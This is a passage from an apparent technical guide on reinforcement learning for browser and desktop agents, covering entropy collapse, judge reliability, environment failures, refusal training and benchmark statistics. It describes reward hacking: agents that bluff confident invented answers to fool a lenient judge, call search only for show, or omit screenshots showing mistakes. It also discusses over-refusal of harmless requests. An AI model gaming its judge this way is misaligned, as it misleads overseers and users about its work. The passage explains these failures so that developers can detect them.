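The entropy of a choice between two options is 0.69 when both are equally likely, 0.20 when the split is 95% to 5%, and 0.06 when it is 99% to 1%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a search agent whose entropy fell steadily from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. By then the agent had stopped exploring. If every token were a choice between two options, the split would have moved from about 95% to 5% to about 99% to 1%. In practice, the average covers many near-certain tokens and a few open choices, so it probably helps to record the entropy of actions separately from that of thoughts.

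Suppose the flight agent usually uses a site's search box and opens the menu in 10% of attempts. On a site where only the menu works, 57% of groups of eight attempts include at least one that uses the menu. If training on other sites makes the agent open the menu in only 1% of attempts, just 8% of groups do. In the other 92%, every attempt fails in the same way, so every advantage is zero and the agent can't learn that the menu works. Reward levels off even though the agent could have learned more.

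### ComputerRL and Entropulse

*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best-documented case among computer-use agents, trained desktop agents on up to 1,024 attempts at once, each in its own Ubuntu virtual machine with two processor cores and 4 GB of memory. Seven servers ran the virtual machines, and the attempts and model updates ran asynchronously.

ComputerRL's agents can click and type, and can also call 103 functions written for six common applications, for example to edit a spreadsheet directly. These functions raised GPT-4o's success rate on OSWorld from 11.2% to 26.2% without any training, so ComputerRL's scores aren't comparable with those of agents that only click and type.

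Training had four phases:

1. The developers fine-tuned a model on more than 180,000 steps from successful attempts by several stronger models, covering about 8,000 tasks.
2. They used a form of GRPO with 16 attempts per task. Programs checked the results, and each correctly formatted action in a successful attempt earned a reward of 1. After 180 training steps, progress had nearly stopped and entropy had fallen.
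3. They fine-tuned the model on successful attempts saved from the second phase, choosing at random among the successes for each task. This is the step they call Entropulse.
4. They resumed reinforcement learning for another 180 steps.

Entropulse works because the saved attempts come from many versions of the model. Early versions still varied their actions, so their successes include methods that the latest version rarely uses. The phase is also fairly quick because the attempts already exist. For the agent that reads screenshots, Entropulse took 11 hours, compared with 58 hours for the two phases of reinforcement learning.

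Lai and colleagues used OSWorld to measure the effect of each phase on Qwen2.5-14B, which reads a text listing of the screen. The last column covers OSWorld's workflow tasks, which span several applications.

| Phase | All OSWorld tasks | Workflow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% | 3.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.9% | 10.8% |
| First reinforcement learning phase | 42.0% | 16.1% |
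| Entropulse | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| Second reinforcement learning phase | 45.8% | 27.2% |

Entropulse left the overall score about the same, as intended, and raised the model's entropy. The second phase then added 4.3 points. The final model completed about 14 more of OSWorld's 369 tasks than the model at the end of the first phase, with the largest gain on workflow tasks. With only a single model, a difference of that size could be chance.

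These scores also don't separate the effect of Entropulse from that of 180 more steps of reinforcement learning. To isolate Entropulse's effect, Lai and colleagues ran the second phase with and without it. In both runs they reset the reference model, which GRPO penalises the trained model for drifting away from. The run with Entropulse had higher entropy and earned more reward. This is good evidence that Entropulse helped training to continue, but training reward doesn't show how many points it added on OSWorld.

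Scores differ between the *ComputerRL* preprint (2025) and the later conference version. The conference version gives 48.9% on OSWorld for the best agent, which reads screenshots, and 48.1% for an agent based on a text-only model. On OSWorld-Verified, the two agents scored 48.0% and 47.3%, respectively.

Developers can also try to slow the fall in entropy from the start, for example by raising the upper clipping limit, which mostly helps unlikely actions. With a limit of 0.2, training on one batch can raise a token's probability from 1% to only 1.2%, while a token that already has a probability of 80% can rise to 96%. Lai and colleagues found that a higher limit slowed the fall in entropy but also made the agent improve much more slowly. They found an early checkpoint more useful, and started reinforcement learning from the model after the first of three fine-tuning epochs because its actions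 were more varied.

An entropy bonus is another possibility, but too much entropy is also harmful. In a later version of the search agent in *What Broke & Why*, entropy shot up instead of collapsing. An agent in that state still explores, but its behaviour becomes incoherent.

Falling entropy therefore isn't enough to diagnose a collapse. OpenWebRL trained its agent without an entropy bonus, and the agent still became much better at completing a task at least once in four attempts. A developer can run each task in a fixed set eight times at every checkpoint, then compare the single-attempt success rate with the share of tasks completed at least once. If that share falls towards the single-attempt rate, the agent is losing useful alternatives. If both rise together, lower entropy probably just means the agent has learned what to do.

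### Exploiting the judge

Reinforcement learning makes a kind of failure more common if the judge tends to accept it. For example, an agent might give a confident answer without opening the relevant page, or stop after meeting two of a task's three conditions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that call a search tool because the task requires it but then answer from prior knowledge, which a judge would miss if it checked only whether a search was made.

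In OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues repeated their training on live websites with different judges. With GPT-4.1 or their own 8-billion-parameter judge, reward and the success rate on Online-Mind2Web rose together. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, training reward rose higher than with the other two, but the agent's success rate on Online-Mind2Web was much lower. The benchmark also uses a model to score attempts, so this isn't the same as a human check. But the agent hadn't trained against that model, so the gap between training reward and benchmark success is a useful warning.

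A judge's average error rate can hide the problem. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a set of hard tasks. The judge accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of ordinary failures, but it accepts 30% of attempts in which the agent bluffs, meaning that it stops at once and gives a confident, invented answer. An honest attempt then earns an average reward of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, while a bluff earns 0.30. Training therefore favours bluffing:

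| Share of attempts that are bluffs | Average reward | True success rate | Failures among accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 20% | 31% |
| Half | 0.28 | 10% | 68% |
| All | 0.30 | 0% | 100% |

When the developer first measured this judge, the agent hardly ever bluffed, so the judge appeared to accept only 10% of failures. By the time half the attempts are bluffs, reward has risen slightly but the true success rate has halved. A person could catch this by regularly checking thirty accepted attempts from each checkpoint, which would usually be enough to distinguish a 31% failure rate from 68%. The sample should come from accepted attempts because rejected ones don't include the failures the judge rewards.

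Attempt length is another useful but ambiguous clue. OpenWebRL's agent needed fewer steps as it improved, but a bluffing agent would also take fewer steps. In EvoCUA, agents stopped early after training on too many examples of declaring success, even though that stage had no judge to exploit. The developer has to read some of the short attempts and check whether the agent visited the pages its answer depends on.

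One remedy is to train the judge on the agent's own attempts, so that it learns to recognise the failures the agent produces. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), another survey, credits WebRL with this approach. Yang and colleagues trained their judge on 12,500 attempts from online training, with GPT-4.1's verdicts as labels. Agent training was stable with this judge but not with an untrained one of the same size. Part of the benefit may have come from imitating GPT-4.1, a stronger judge. A judge trained once can also become outdated as the agent starts to fail in new ways, so the developer may have to retrain it with recent attempts added.

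A judge can also look for evidence itself. The survey describes ProRe, in which one model decides what needs checking and another carries out the checks in the live environment. After a booking task, for example, the second model could open the list of bookings instead of trusting a confirmation message. In SmartSnap, the agent must capture screenshots that prove it did the task, so that a small judge needs to examine only those. But because the agent chooses the evidence, it could learn to leave out screenshots that show a mistake. According to the survey, keeping judges reliable during long training remains an open problem.

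### When the environment fails

Obstacles such as blocked pages caused 51 of the 100 failed attempts that Yang and colleagues reviewed. If the software counts these as ordinary failures, training makes correct actions less likely.

Suppose that, in a group of eight attempts, four succeed, two fail through the agent's own mistakes, and the site blocks the other two. If blocked attempts count as failures, the average reward is 0.5, and the blocked attempts get an advantage of −1, the same as the real mistakes. If the software leaves them out, the average reward over the remaining six is 0.67. The successes then get +0.71 and the real mistakes −1.41, so the update discourages the agent's mistakes more strongly.

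A site that blocks some attempts does more harm to the model than one that blocks them all, because partial blocking creates differences in reward that have nothing to do with skill. When every attempt in a group is blocked, the group has no effect on the update. If a shop's site blocks half of the attempts and a search engine blocks none, the agent may learn to answer from search results, where prices are often out of date. That would make the agent worse for users whose own browsers aren't blocked.

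When a website changes its layout or blocks the agent, success tends to drop on that site within a day or so, whereas a real decline in ability usually shows on many sites. Rerunning an older version of the agent on the same tasks helps to distinguish the two causes, since its ability hasn't changed. If it scores lower than it did before, the site is probably responsible.

OpenWebRL's software retries pages that fail to load, sets time limits, and records whether the site or the agent caused each failure. Yang and colleagues also report a separate success rate that leaves out attempts ended by blocked pages or lost browser sessions. An agent can cause some blocks itself, for instance by reloading a page twenty times, and leaving out those attempts would hide a fault in the agent. Developers should therefore publish how many attempts they leave out.

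Virtual machines avoid blocking but have other problems. When Lai and colleagues ran many copies of OSWorld's original desktop environment at once, the machines froze, lost their network addresses or dropped their connections. The team rebuilt the environment with lighter virtual machines and spread them over several servers. Sending many screenshots still stalled the network at times, and compressing the images reduced the load. A frozen desktop looks much like an agent whose clicks have no effect, so the software should check that the machine still responds before recording a failure.

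Expired tasks are harder to notice because the site works normally. A task to book a Seattle-to-Boston flight for 12 March becomes impossible after that date. The agent should tell the user so, but a judge that requires a selected flight would reject this response and might accept a flight on another date. The agent would then learn to change the user's dates without asking. Developers can give each task an expiry date, or write the date relative to the day of the attempt, such as "three weeks from today".

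### Harmful requests

An agent that can fill in forms and post messages can also help with fraud or harassment. Training only for task completion does nothing to prevent this and can make it worse. If a harmful request is among the training tasks, a judge that checks only for completion gives each refusal a reward of 0. If the agent refuses in seven of eight attempts and complies in one, GRPO strongly reinforces the attempt in which it complied. Developers therefore need to remove such tasks or reward refusal on them.

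Ai2 trained MolmoWeb 2 on about 4,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. Le Fil IA reports that this raised the 27-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on WebTailBench-Refusals, a test of harmful web tasks, from 61.9% to 95.5%. The rate held after reinforcement learning, so the examples were added earlier, during supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning didn't undo the refusals, which is encouraging. WATTBA mentions harmful requests in the practice data, and if the reinforcement learning tasks included some, the judge may have rewarded refusals directly. If they didn't, the refusals may have survived because training on ordinary tasks seldom affects how the agent responds to harmful ones. Another developer shouldn't count on the same result without testing for it.

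The smaller model is less reliable. Local Model Watch gives these figures from Ai2's documentation for the 9-billion-parameter version after reinforcement learning, along with Ai2's results for Microsoft's model of the same size:

| Model | Refusals on WebTailBench-Refusals | SafeArena safety score |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb2-9B | 88.9% | 32.4 |
| Fara1.5-9B | 93.4% | 23.9 |

MolmoWeb2-9B fails to refuse 11.1% of the harmful requests, compared with 4.5% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Ai2 also warns in its documentation that the model won't refuse every harmful request.

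SafeArena is another benchmark of harmful web tasks, and a higher normalised score presumably means a safer agent. If so, MolmoWeb2-9B is safer than Fara1.5-9B on SafeArena, even though Fara1.5-9B refuses more requests on the other test. Neither model scores high on SafeArena, which suggests that an agent can refuse most requests on one test and still be far from safe on another.

Refusal training may also make an agent decline legitimate requests, such as finding a shop that sells kitchen knives. The 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on ordinary tasks kept rising during reinforcement learning, so the refusal examples evidently didn't prevent it from improving. But to directly measure any harm from the examples, a developer would have to train the same model with and without them, then compare the two versions' scores on ordinary tasks and how often each refuses harmless requests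 that sound suspicious.

Even a low rate of mistaken refusals matters because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the agent refuses 95.5% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it would refuse about ten harmless ones and one harmful one, so about 91% of its refusals would be mistakes.

### Real consequences of practice

On live sites, reinforcement learning repeats any purchase, message or cancellation, because the agent tries each task many times. A task such as "ask the landlord whether the flat is still available" would send eight messages in one group of eight attempts, and up to 80 if the task came up in ten rounds. This repetition is as much of a problem when the attempts succeed as when they fail.

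Developers mostly prevent this by choosing look-up tasks that need no login, since an agent with no account or saved card can't complete most purchases. Amazon AGI Lab has agents practice riskier tasks on its imitation sites, and Fara1.5's developers used mock email and calendar applications. Local Model Watch notes that MolmoWeb 2's training didn't focus on logins and payments. Ai2 recommends that users run the model in an isolated browser, with someone watching who can stop it.

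These measures leave some gaps. Many sites accept contact forms, comments and newsletter sign-ups without an account, and an agent that explores at random will sometimes submit one. Developers have published much less about how they block such actions during training than about rewards and algorithms. A reasonable safeguard would be to have the browser software block any submission that the task doesn't require and log it for review. The reward can't prevent these submissions, because the judge scores an attempt only after the message has been sent.

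Training also puts load on the websites the agent visits. AsyncWebRL collected about 3,100 attempts an hour, which at ten steps each is nearly nine actions a second across all sites. If a tenth of the attempts went to a single site, it would receive almost one action per second throughout training. That would hardly affect a large shop's site, but it might affect a small club's or charity's. WebGym's tasks spread the load over more than 127,000 sites, while a smaller set of tasks can concentrate it. Limiting simultaneous attempts per site is easy and also makes sites less likely to block the agent.

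Site owners often use blocking to refuse automated visitors. Yang and colleagues' main tests used a browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, which gives a better measure of the agent's ability but also bypasses a barrier that some owners intended. When Ai2 released the first MolmoWeb, the AI news site The Decoder listed how to handle terms of service and how to prevent irreversible actions among the open questions. Ai2 answered that releasing everything openly lets more people work on them.

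Copies of websites are the obvious place for agents to practise tasks that send, buy or delete something. Developers may lose little by keeping these tasks off the live web, judging by WebHarbor's results on WebArena.

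## Testing whether the trained model is better

The usual evidence that training improved a model is a higher benchmark score than the starting model's. But the score also depends on who judges the attempts, how many steps the agent gets and how many sites block it. Scores also vary from run to run.

### How an attempt becomes a score

Most benchmarks mark each attempt as a pass or a fail and report the share of passes. On WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, a judge reads the record of an attempt and gives one verdict. Odysseys has a rubric for each task, and the judge marks each item separately. WebArena and OSWorld mostly use programs that check the state of the application or compare the agent's answer with a stored one.

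| Benchmark | Tasks | What decides | 95% margin at a score of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 643 | Judge | ±3.8 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | Judge | ±5.5 |
| DeepShop | 150 | Judge | ±7.8 |
| Odysseys | 200 | Judge with a rubric | ±6.8 |
| WebArena | 812 | Mostly programs | ±3.4 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 369 | Mostly programs | ±5.0 |

The 95% margin of error for an agent that completes a share *p* of *n* tasks is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This assumes that the judge or program grading the tasks makes no mistakes.

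Developers can report Odysseys results in two ways. Partial completion is the average share of rubric items that the agent met, while perfect completion is the share of tasks where it met every item. An agent that meets five of a task's six items gets 83% for partial completion on that task but no credit for perfect completion. If an agent had an independent 85% chance of meeting each item on six-item tasks, its average partial completion would be 85%, but its perfect completion would be only 38%.

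Partial scores are useful early in training, when a model may complete almost no long tasks. But someone who asked for a flight, a hotel and a hire car on matching dates may have little use for two of the three, so perfect completion is usually closer to what users need. Ai2's Odysseys scores for MolmoWeb 2 measure perfect completion.

### The same agent under different judges

The choice of judge can move a score by tens of points. Rosset and colleagues' comparison of three judges with human verdicts, all on the same Online-Mind2Web attempts, gives the error rates needed to calculate the effect. If a judge accepts a share *q* of true successes and a share *f* of failures, an agent with a true success rate *s* gets a score of *qs* + *f*(1 − *s*):

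| Judge | True rate 30% | True rate 50% | True rate 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 54% | 64% | 74% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 26% | 39% | 51% |

A lenient judge also makes improvement look smaller, because the score changes by only *q* − *f* times the true change. If the true success rate rose from 50% to 70%, the score would rise by 5.6 points with WebVoyager's judge and 12.2 points with the Universal Verifier. These figures are rough, since the error rates come from 106 attempts by a single agent and would differ for an agent that fails in other ways.

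Gaps this large also appear in published results. Yang and colleagues reported that the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of their OpenWebRL agent both scored 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web. In Ai2's comparison, which Local Model Watch reproduces, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 28.3% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the judge. Fara1.5-9B scored 63.4% in Microsoft's tests and 50.9% in Ai2's. The larger OpenWebRL agent is therefore 3.6 points ahead of Fara1.5-9B on their developers' scores but 22.6 points behind it on Ai2's.

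The judge may not account for the whole difference, because the step limit, the browser service and the state of the websites may also have changed. OpenWebRL's agent also relies on text reports about its actions and on its own earlier thoughts, and it did much worse when Yang and colleagues trained it without them. If Ai2's test software left out either of these, that alone would lower the score.

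Another possibility is that reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 taught the agent to produce results that older judges accept but GPT-6 Luna rejects. Fara1.5-9B, which had no reinforcement learning, saw its score fall much less under the new judge. This fits the explanation, but two agents aren't enough to establish it.

Ai2's comparison also mixes scores from different testers. On DeepShop, Ai2 itself measured MolmoWeb2-9B's 65.8%, while the 65.3% for the larger OpenWebRL agent matches the figure Yang and colleagues published. The close scores may therefore be weak evidence that the two agents perform similarly.

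### Step limits, blocked sites, old tasks and retries

Gupta and colleagues allowed MolmoWeb 100 steps per attempt, while Yang and colleagues allowed their agent 30. In Fara-7B's demonstrations, successful attempts at shopping lists averaged about 50 steps, so many would have failed under a 30-step limit. Even under the same limit, OpenWebRL's agent could take more actions than MolmoWeb, because it can combine several actions in one step and MolmoWeb can't.

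The browser service affects how many sites let the agent in, as the rise in Fara-7B's flight-booking successes with Browserbase suggests. WebHarbor found about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks blocked, so an agent that couldn't get past the blocks and got no credit for blocked tasks could score at most about 62%.

They also found that 22% of WebVoyager tasks were out of date. If all of these counted as failures, no agent could score more than 78%, yet MolmoWeb2-27B scores 94.2%. Presumably, either Ai2 updated or removed old tasks, or the judge accepted answers that no longer fit them. Teams that update the tasks differently are running slightly different tests. Yang and colleagues warn that website changes may affect comparisons with earlier results most on WebVoyager, which dates from January 2024.

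Allowing retries has one of the largest effects on an agent's score. Gupta and colleagues found that giving the 8-billion-parameter MolmoWeb four attempts instead of one raised its score on Online-Mind2Web by 25 points. A four-attempt score fairly measures what an agent can do if there is a reliable way to pick out the successful attempt, but it isn't comparable with another agent's single-attempt score.

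### MolmoWeb 2's two sets of scores

A post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026) notes that Ai2's paper gives two sets of scores for the 27-billion-parameter MolmoWeb 2. The ranges are 95% intervals, and the last row gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores for comparison.

| | Online-Mind2Web | Odysseys, perfect completion |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb2-27B, headline | 75.3% | 46.0% |
| MolmoWeb2-27B, appendix | 63.0% (57.3–68.3%) | 34.5% (28.0–41.0%) |
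| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8% | 44.5% |

MolmoWeb 2 scores higher than Opus 4.6 on Odysseys and Online-Mind2Web in the headline results, but lower on both in the appendix. The headline lead on Odysseys is only three tasks out of 200. For that comparison, Ai2 measured MolmoWeb 2's score but used an officially reported score for Opus 4.6, whereas on Online-Mind2Web Ai2 ran its own test of Opus 4.6.

Chance is unlikely to explain the differences of 12.3 points on Online-Mind2Web and 11.5 points on Odysseys. If both evaluations used the same tasks, chance could affect the differences only through variation between runs. Even if that variation were as large as possible, the standard error of the difference would be 3.7 points on Online-Mind2Web and 4.9 on Odysseys.

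The forum post's author thinks the evaluation settings probably differed, but is guessing and doesn't say which setting. A stricter judge, a shorter step limit or a different browser service could each lower both scores. So could the wrong prompt template, which the author warns reduces the model's score even though its output looks normal. The appendix could also describe an earlier checkpoint, since its scores are below the 66.8% and 38.5% of the finished 9-billion-parameter model. None of these explanations is established, so neither set of scores supports a firm ranking against Opus 4.6. A sound comparison would require running both models with the same settings.

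The headline score on Online-Mind2Web may also be inflated, because GPT-6 Luna both judged those attempts and supplied the reward when Ai2 trained the model on 20,000 tasks with reinforcement learning. If the model learned habits that GPT-6 Luna overrates, its score would be too high compared with that of Opus 4.6, which had no such training. Having a second judge or people check the attempts would show how large this effect is.

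Ai2 ran each benchmark once and averaged three passes of the judge, according to the post. Averaging evens out inconsistent verdicts, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time. A single run of each benchmark also can't show how much the agent's results vary between runs.

### A small test from start to finish

A test on a single controlled application avoids many of these problems. NVIDIA (2026) published a tutorial in November on training its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL model for one browser workflow. In a test application called Support Desk Lab, the agent has to find a customer's record, look up the requested information and submit a support request with the right contact and priority. A verifier scores the attempts, and GRPO updates the model.

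According to the AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, success on 20 held-out tasks rose from 50% to 85%. The trained model completed seven tasks that the original had failed, and it lost none:

| | Trained model succeeded | Trained model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original succeeded | 10 | 0 |
| Original failed | 7 | 3 |

With so few tasks, the simple margin formula breaks down. It would put the trained model's success rate between 69% and slightly over 100%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values:

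(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.85, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, the interval is about 64% to 95%. For the original model's 10 successes, it is about 30% to 70%.

The two intervals overlap, but that doesn't mean the difference is chance. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a developer can compare them task by task. The exact version of McNemar's test looks only at tasks where the outcome changed. If training had made no difference, each of the seven changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The probability that all seven would go the same way is

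*p* = 2 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.016

The same rise from 50% to 85% would be less convincing if the trained model had solved nine tasks it failed before training and failed two it used to solve, because the *p*-value would then be about 0.065. A developer should therefore publish the result for each task along with the two percentages.

So training probably improved the agent on this workflow, though by how much is uncertain. The absence of losses is weak evidence that training did no harm, because the original model completed only ten tasks. Even if training had made the agent fail 26% of the tasks it could do before, a sample of ten would show no losses about one time in 20.

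The calculation also treats the tasks as independent, which may overstate the evidence. In the attempts that NVIDIA compares, the original model found the right customer and entered accurate details, but saved the request with Normal priority instead of Urgent. The trained model set the priority correctly. If most of the seven gains came from this one correction, the model learned a single rule, and the gains are much weaker evidence than seven independent improvements would be. A clearer instruction about priority might have fixed the problem without training, so it would be worth testing the original model with one.

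This is close to the right test for a company whose staff file these requests all day. It provides no evidence about other applications or live websites, where pages change and sites block visitors. It also doesn't show whether the model got worse at other tasks, as EvoCUA-32B did at answering questions about images.

### How many tasks and runs are enough

Gains on the large benchmarks are often only a few points, and variation between runs can hide them. MolmoWeb's one-attempt and four-attempt scores on Online-Mind2Web allow a rough estimate of this variation. If success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve often used for probabilities) fitted to those two scores, about a quarter of the tasks would change outcome between two runs of the same model. Most of these gains and losses would cancel out, but the two overall scores would still differ by more than three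 points about 30% of the time.

Averaging five runs of each model cuts this noise by more than half, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 300 tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gain with one run per model, a developer would need about 780 tasks if the two models got different results on a quarter of them. None of the live-web benchmarks in the first table has that many tasks.

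*LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research questions through web searches, shows how this uncertainty affects rankings. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored 2.9 points higher than GPT-6-Luna-Pro, but the paired 95% interval runs from −5.7 to 12.0, so either model could be better. The 14.7-point gap between GLM-5 and GLM-4.7-Flash is much more reliable because its interval, 8.4 to 20.8, excludes zero.

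### A test procedure

1. **Hold out whole websites.** New tasks on familiar sites can't show whether an agent copes with unfamiliar ones. *Don't Retrain, Remix* (2026) tests agents on kinds of site left out of training and, separately, on new versions of sites that training included. The second test is useful for companies whose own applications change often. The developer also needs two sets of held-out tasks, one for choosing a checkpoint and one for the final test. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of two points, the best of them will look about three points better than it is.

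2. **Keep the judge and settings the same for every checkpoint.** This includes the judge's prompt, the step limit, the randomness in choosing actions, the browser service and the rules for retries. The starting model should run again alongside the new checkpoints, so that changes to the websites affect them all. An old score from before training isn't a reliable baseline on the live web. The final judge should preferably be a different model from the one that supplied the reward. Attempts ended by blocked pages belong in the results too, with one score that counts them as failures and another that leaves them out.

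3. **Run every model at least three times.** The developer averages each model's results on each task, then takes the difference between the two models. To get an interval, software draws the same number of tasks at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results give the interval. McNemar's test is enough when each model has only one attempt per task. Repeating the training itself with another random seed is expensive, but without it the test covers one trained model and not the recipe.

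4. **Have people check a sample.** Reviewers should see both accepted and rejected attempts from each model, without knowing which model made them or what the judge decided. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of all attempts, and reviewers look at 50 accepted and 50 rejected ones. If they confirm 40 of the accepted attempts and find five successes among the rejected ones, the estimated true success rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%. The developer should do this for each model, because training can change which mistakes the judge misses.

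5. **Measure the cost per task.** In *LongSearchEval*, DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4-Flash scored within half a point of each other, but V3.2 made 37.5% fewer searches. A fair comparison includes failed attempts, so the developer divides the total cost by the number of successes. An agent that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $0.20 per completed task. If training raises its success rate to 60% but doubles the cost of each attempt, a completed task costs about $0.33.

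## What each stage adds to success rates

The simplest way to measure what a training stage adds is to test the model before and after it. The difference in scores reflects everything that changed during the stage, such as new tasks, more computing time or a different source of reward. A controlled experiment changes one of these and keeps the rest fixed. Most published figures are before-and-after comparisons, so they measure the effect of the whole stage, not just its algorithm.

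### MolmoWeb 2 before and after reinforcement learning

According to Local Model Watch, Ai2 trained all of the model's weights, including those that process images, and used GRPO for reinforcement learning after two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the model practised on 20,000 live-web tasks with GPT-6 Luna as the judge, according to the PyTorchKR post.

Le Fil IA gives the scores of the 27-billion-parameter model on either side of reinforcement learning:

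| MolmoWeb2-27B | Online-Mind2Web | Odysseys, perfect completion |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 46.0% |

After this stage of training, the model completed about 31 more of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks and 16 more of Odysseys' 200. These gains would be 2.8 and 1.7 standard errors if the model's results on each task before and after training were independent. But a model tends to succeed on the same tasks both times, which makes the comparison more precise. The Online-Mind2Web gain is therefore very unlikely to be chance, and the Odysseys gain is probably real too. However, the lower scores Ai2 reports for the finished model in its appendix, 63.0% and 34.5%, are below even those in the table's first row. A change in how Ai2 tests the model may therefore affect its scores as much as this stage of training does.

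Reinforcement learning helped about as much as tripling the model's size. After all its training, the 9-billion-parameter MolmoWeb 2 scores 66.8% on Online-Mind2Web and 38.5% on Odysseys, slightly more than the 27-billion-parameter version did before reinforcement learning. A developer runs reinforcement learning only once, while the larger model uses more compute at every step. The 4-billion-parameter version reached 60.3% on Online-Mind2Web.

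### Comparing gains from different starting points

Local Model Watch also gives scores for Qwen3.5-9B, the model from which Ai2 trained MolmoWeb2-9B. They cover all three stages together:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | MolmoWeb2-9B | Gain in points | Fatal errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 70.0% | 88.5% | 18.5 | 66% |
| DeepShop | 43.8% | 65.8% | 22.0 | 49% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 29.9% | 66.8% | 36.9 | 67% |
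| WebTailBench2 | 13.5% | 34.5% | 21.0 | 47% |
| Odysseys | 3.7% | 38.5% | 34.8 | 71% |

The last column is a rough way to compare gains from different starting points. Suppose that errors which ruin an attempt occur at random, with an average of λ per attempt. The chance of an attempt without any is then

*P*(success) = e^(−λ), so λ = −ln *P*(success)

On Online-Mind2Web, Qwen3.5-9B's score corresponds to 1.21 fatal errors per attempt and MolmoWeb2-9B's to 0.40, which is 67% lower. The percentages are approximate because the formula wrongly treats all tasks as equally hard.

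By this measure, training helped about as much on WebVoyager as on Odysseys, even though the success rate rose by a quarter on WebVoyager and became ten times as high on Odysseys. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B made few fatal errors on WebVoyager's short tasks, so its success rate had little room to rise. On Odysseys it made more than three per attempt, and removing most of them raised its success rate from near zero to a reasonable level.

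The same effect can make a late training stage look weak. Removing a third of fatal errors raises the success rate from 10% to 22%, from 50% to 63%, or from 90% to only 93%. Reinforcement learning usually comes last, so the gain in percentage points can understate how much it improved an agent that was already good.

Reinforcement learning removed 35% of the larger model's fatal errors on Online-Mind2Web and 20% on Odysseys. If we guess that it removed the same shares of the 9-billion-parameter model's fatal errors, the smaller model would have scored about 54% and 30% after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning would then account for about two thirds of its gain on Online-Mind2Web and three quarters on Odysseys.

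This guess seems realistic because Microsoft's Fara1.5-9B, which is also built on Qwen3.5 but was trained without reinforcement learning, scored 50.9% and 28.5% in Ai2's tests. A direct measurement is also possible, because Ai2 released the checkpoints from both rounds of supervised fine-tuning.

### How much the judge could explain

GPT-6 Luna also judged the Online-Mind2Web attempts, so part of the rise from 64.8% to 75.3% could come from the agent learning to write more convincing wrong answers.

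Suppose that GPT-6 Luna accepts 90% of true successes and, before reinforcement learning, 10% of failures. A score of 64.8% then means a true success rate of 68.5%. If training left that rate unchanged, the judge would have to accept 43% of failures afterwards to produce a score of 75.3%, an increase that would probably be obvious to anyone who read a few dozen accepted attempts. A rise from 10% to 20% would be much harder to notice and would add about three points to the score, so a shared judge could plausibly account for part of the gain.

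The new training tasks may also explain some of the improvement. MolmoWeb 2 practiced on live sites during reinforcement learning, and WATTBA reports that the practice included harder tasks and tasks that span several websites. Odysseys tests tasks that span several sites. Another round of supervised fine-tuning on similar tasks might have produced some of the same improvement.

To test whether more imitation would match the gain from GRPO, a developer could have a teacher attempt the 20,000 tasks, fine-tune one copy of the model on the teacher's successful attempts, and train another copy with GRPO. With the first MolmoWeb, using ten times as many demonstrations of the same kind added only about five points on WebVoyager. That suggests more imitation wouldn't match the gain, but it is weak evidence about demonstrations of new kinds of task.

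### Other agents with scores for each stage

We can do the same calculation for each stage separately, using the agents from earlier sections. The second figure for ComputerRL, a desktop agent, includes Entropulse and both phases of reinforcement learning.

| Agent and benchmark | Score before training | Fatal errors removed by SFT | Fatal errors removed by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
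| OpenWebRL, 4B, Online-Mind2Web | 32.0% | 34% | 47% |
| OpenWebRL, 8B, Online-Mind2Web | 38.7% | 35% | 35% |
| WebAgent-R1, 3B, WebArena-Lite | 6.1% | 42% | 33% |
| WebAgent-R1, 8B, WebArena-Lite | 8.5% | 36% | 49% |
| ComputerRL, 14B, OSWorld (desktop) | 15.2% | 39% | 32% |

Each stage removed between a third and a half of the remaining fatal errors. The reductions are surprisingly similar, since the agents range from 3 to 14 billion parameters, and OpenWebRL used 412 demonstrations while WebAgent-R1 used 9,460. Publication bias may partly explain this, because teams whose agents didn't improve have less reason to write a paper.

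Reported gains from rejection sampling are smaller. One round removed about 9% of the fatal errors of EvoCUA's 32-billion-parameter desktop agent and less than 4% of BrowserAgent's. Both rounds followed other fine-tuning, and BrowserAgent used only about a thousand of its own successful runs, so these results don't show how much a large rejection-sampling stage can add.

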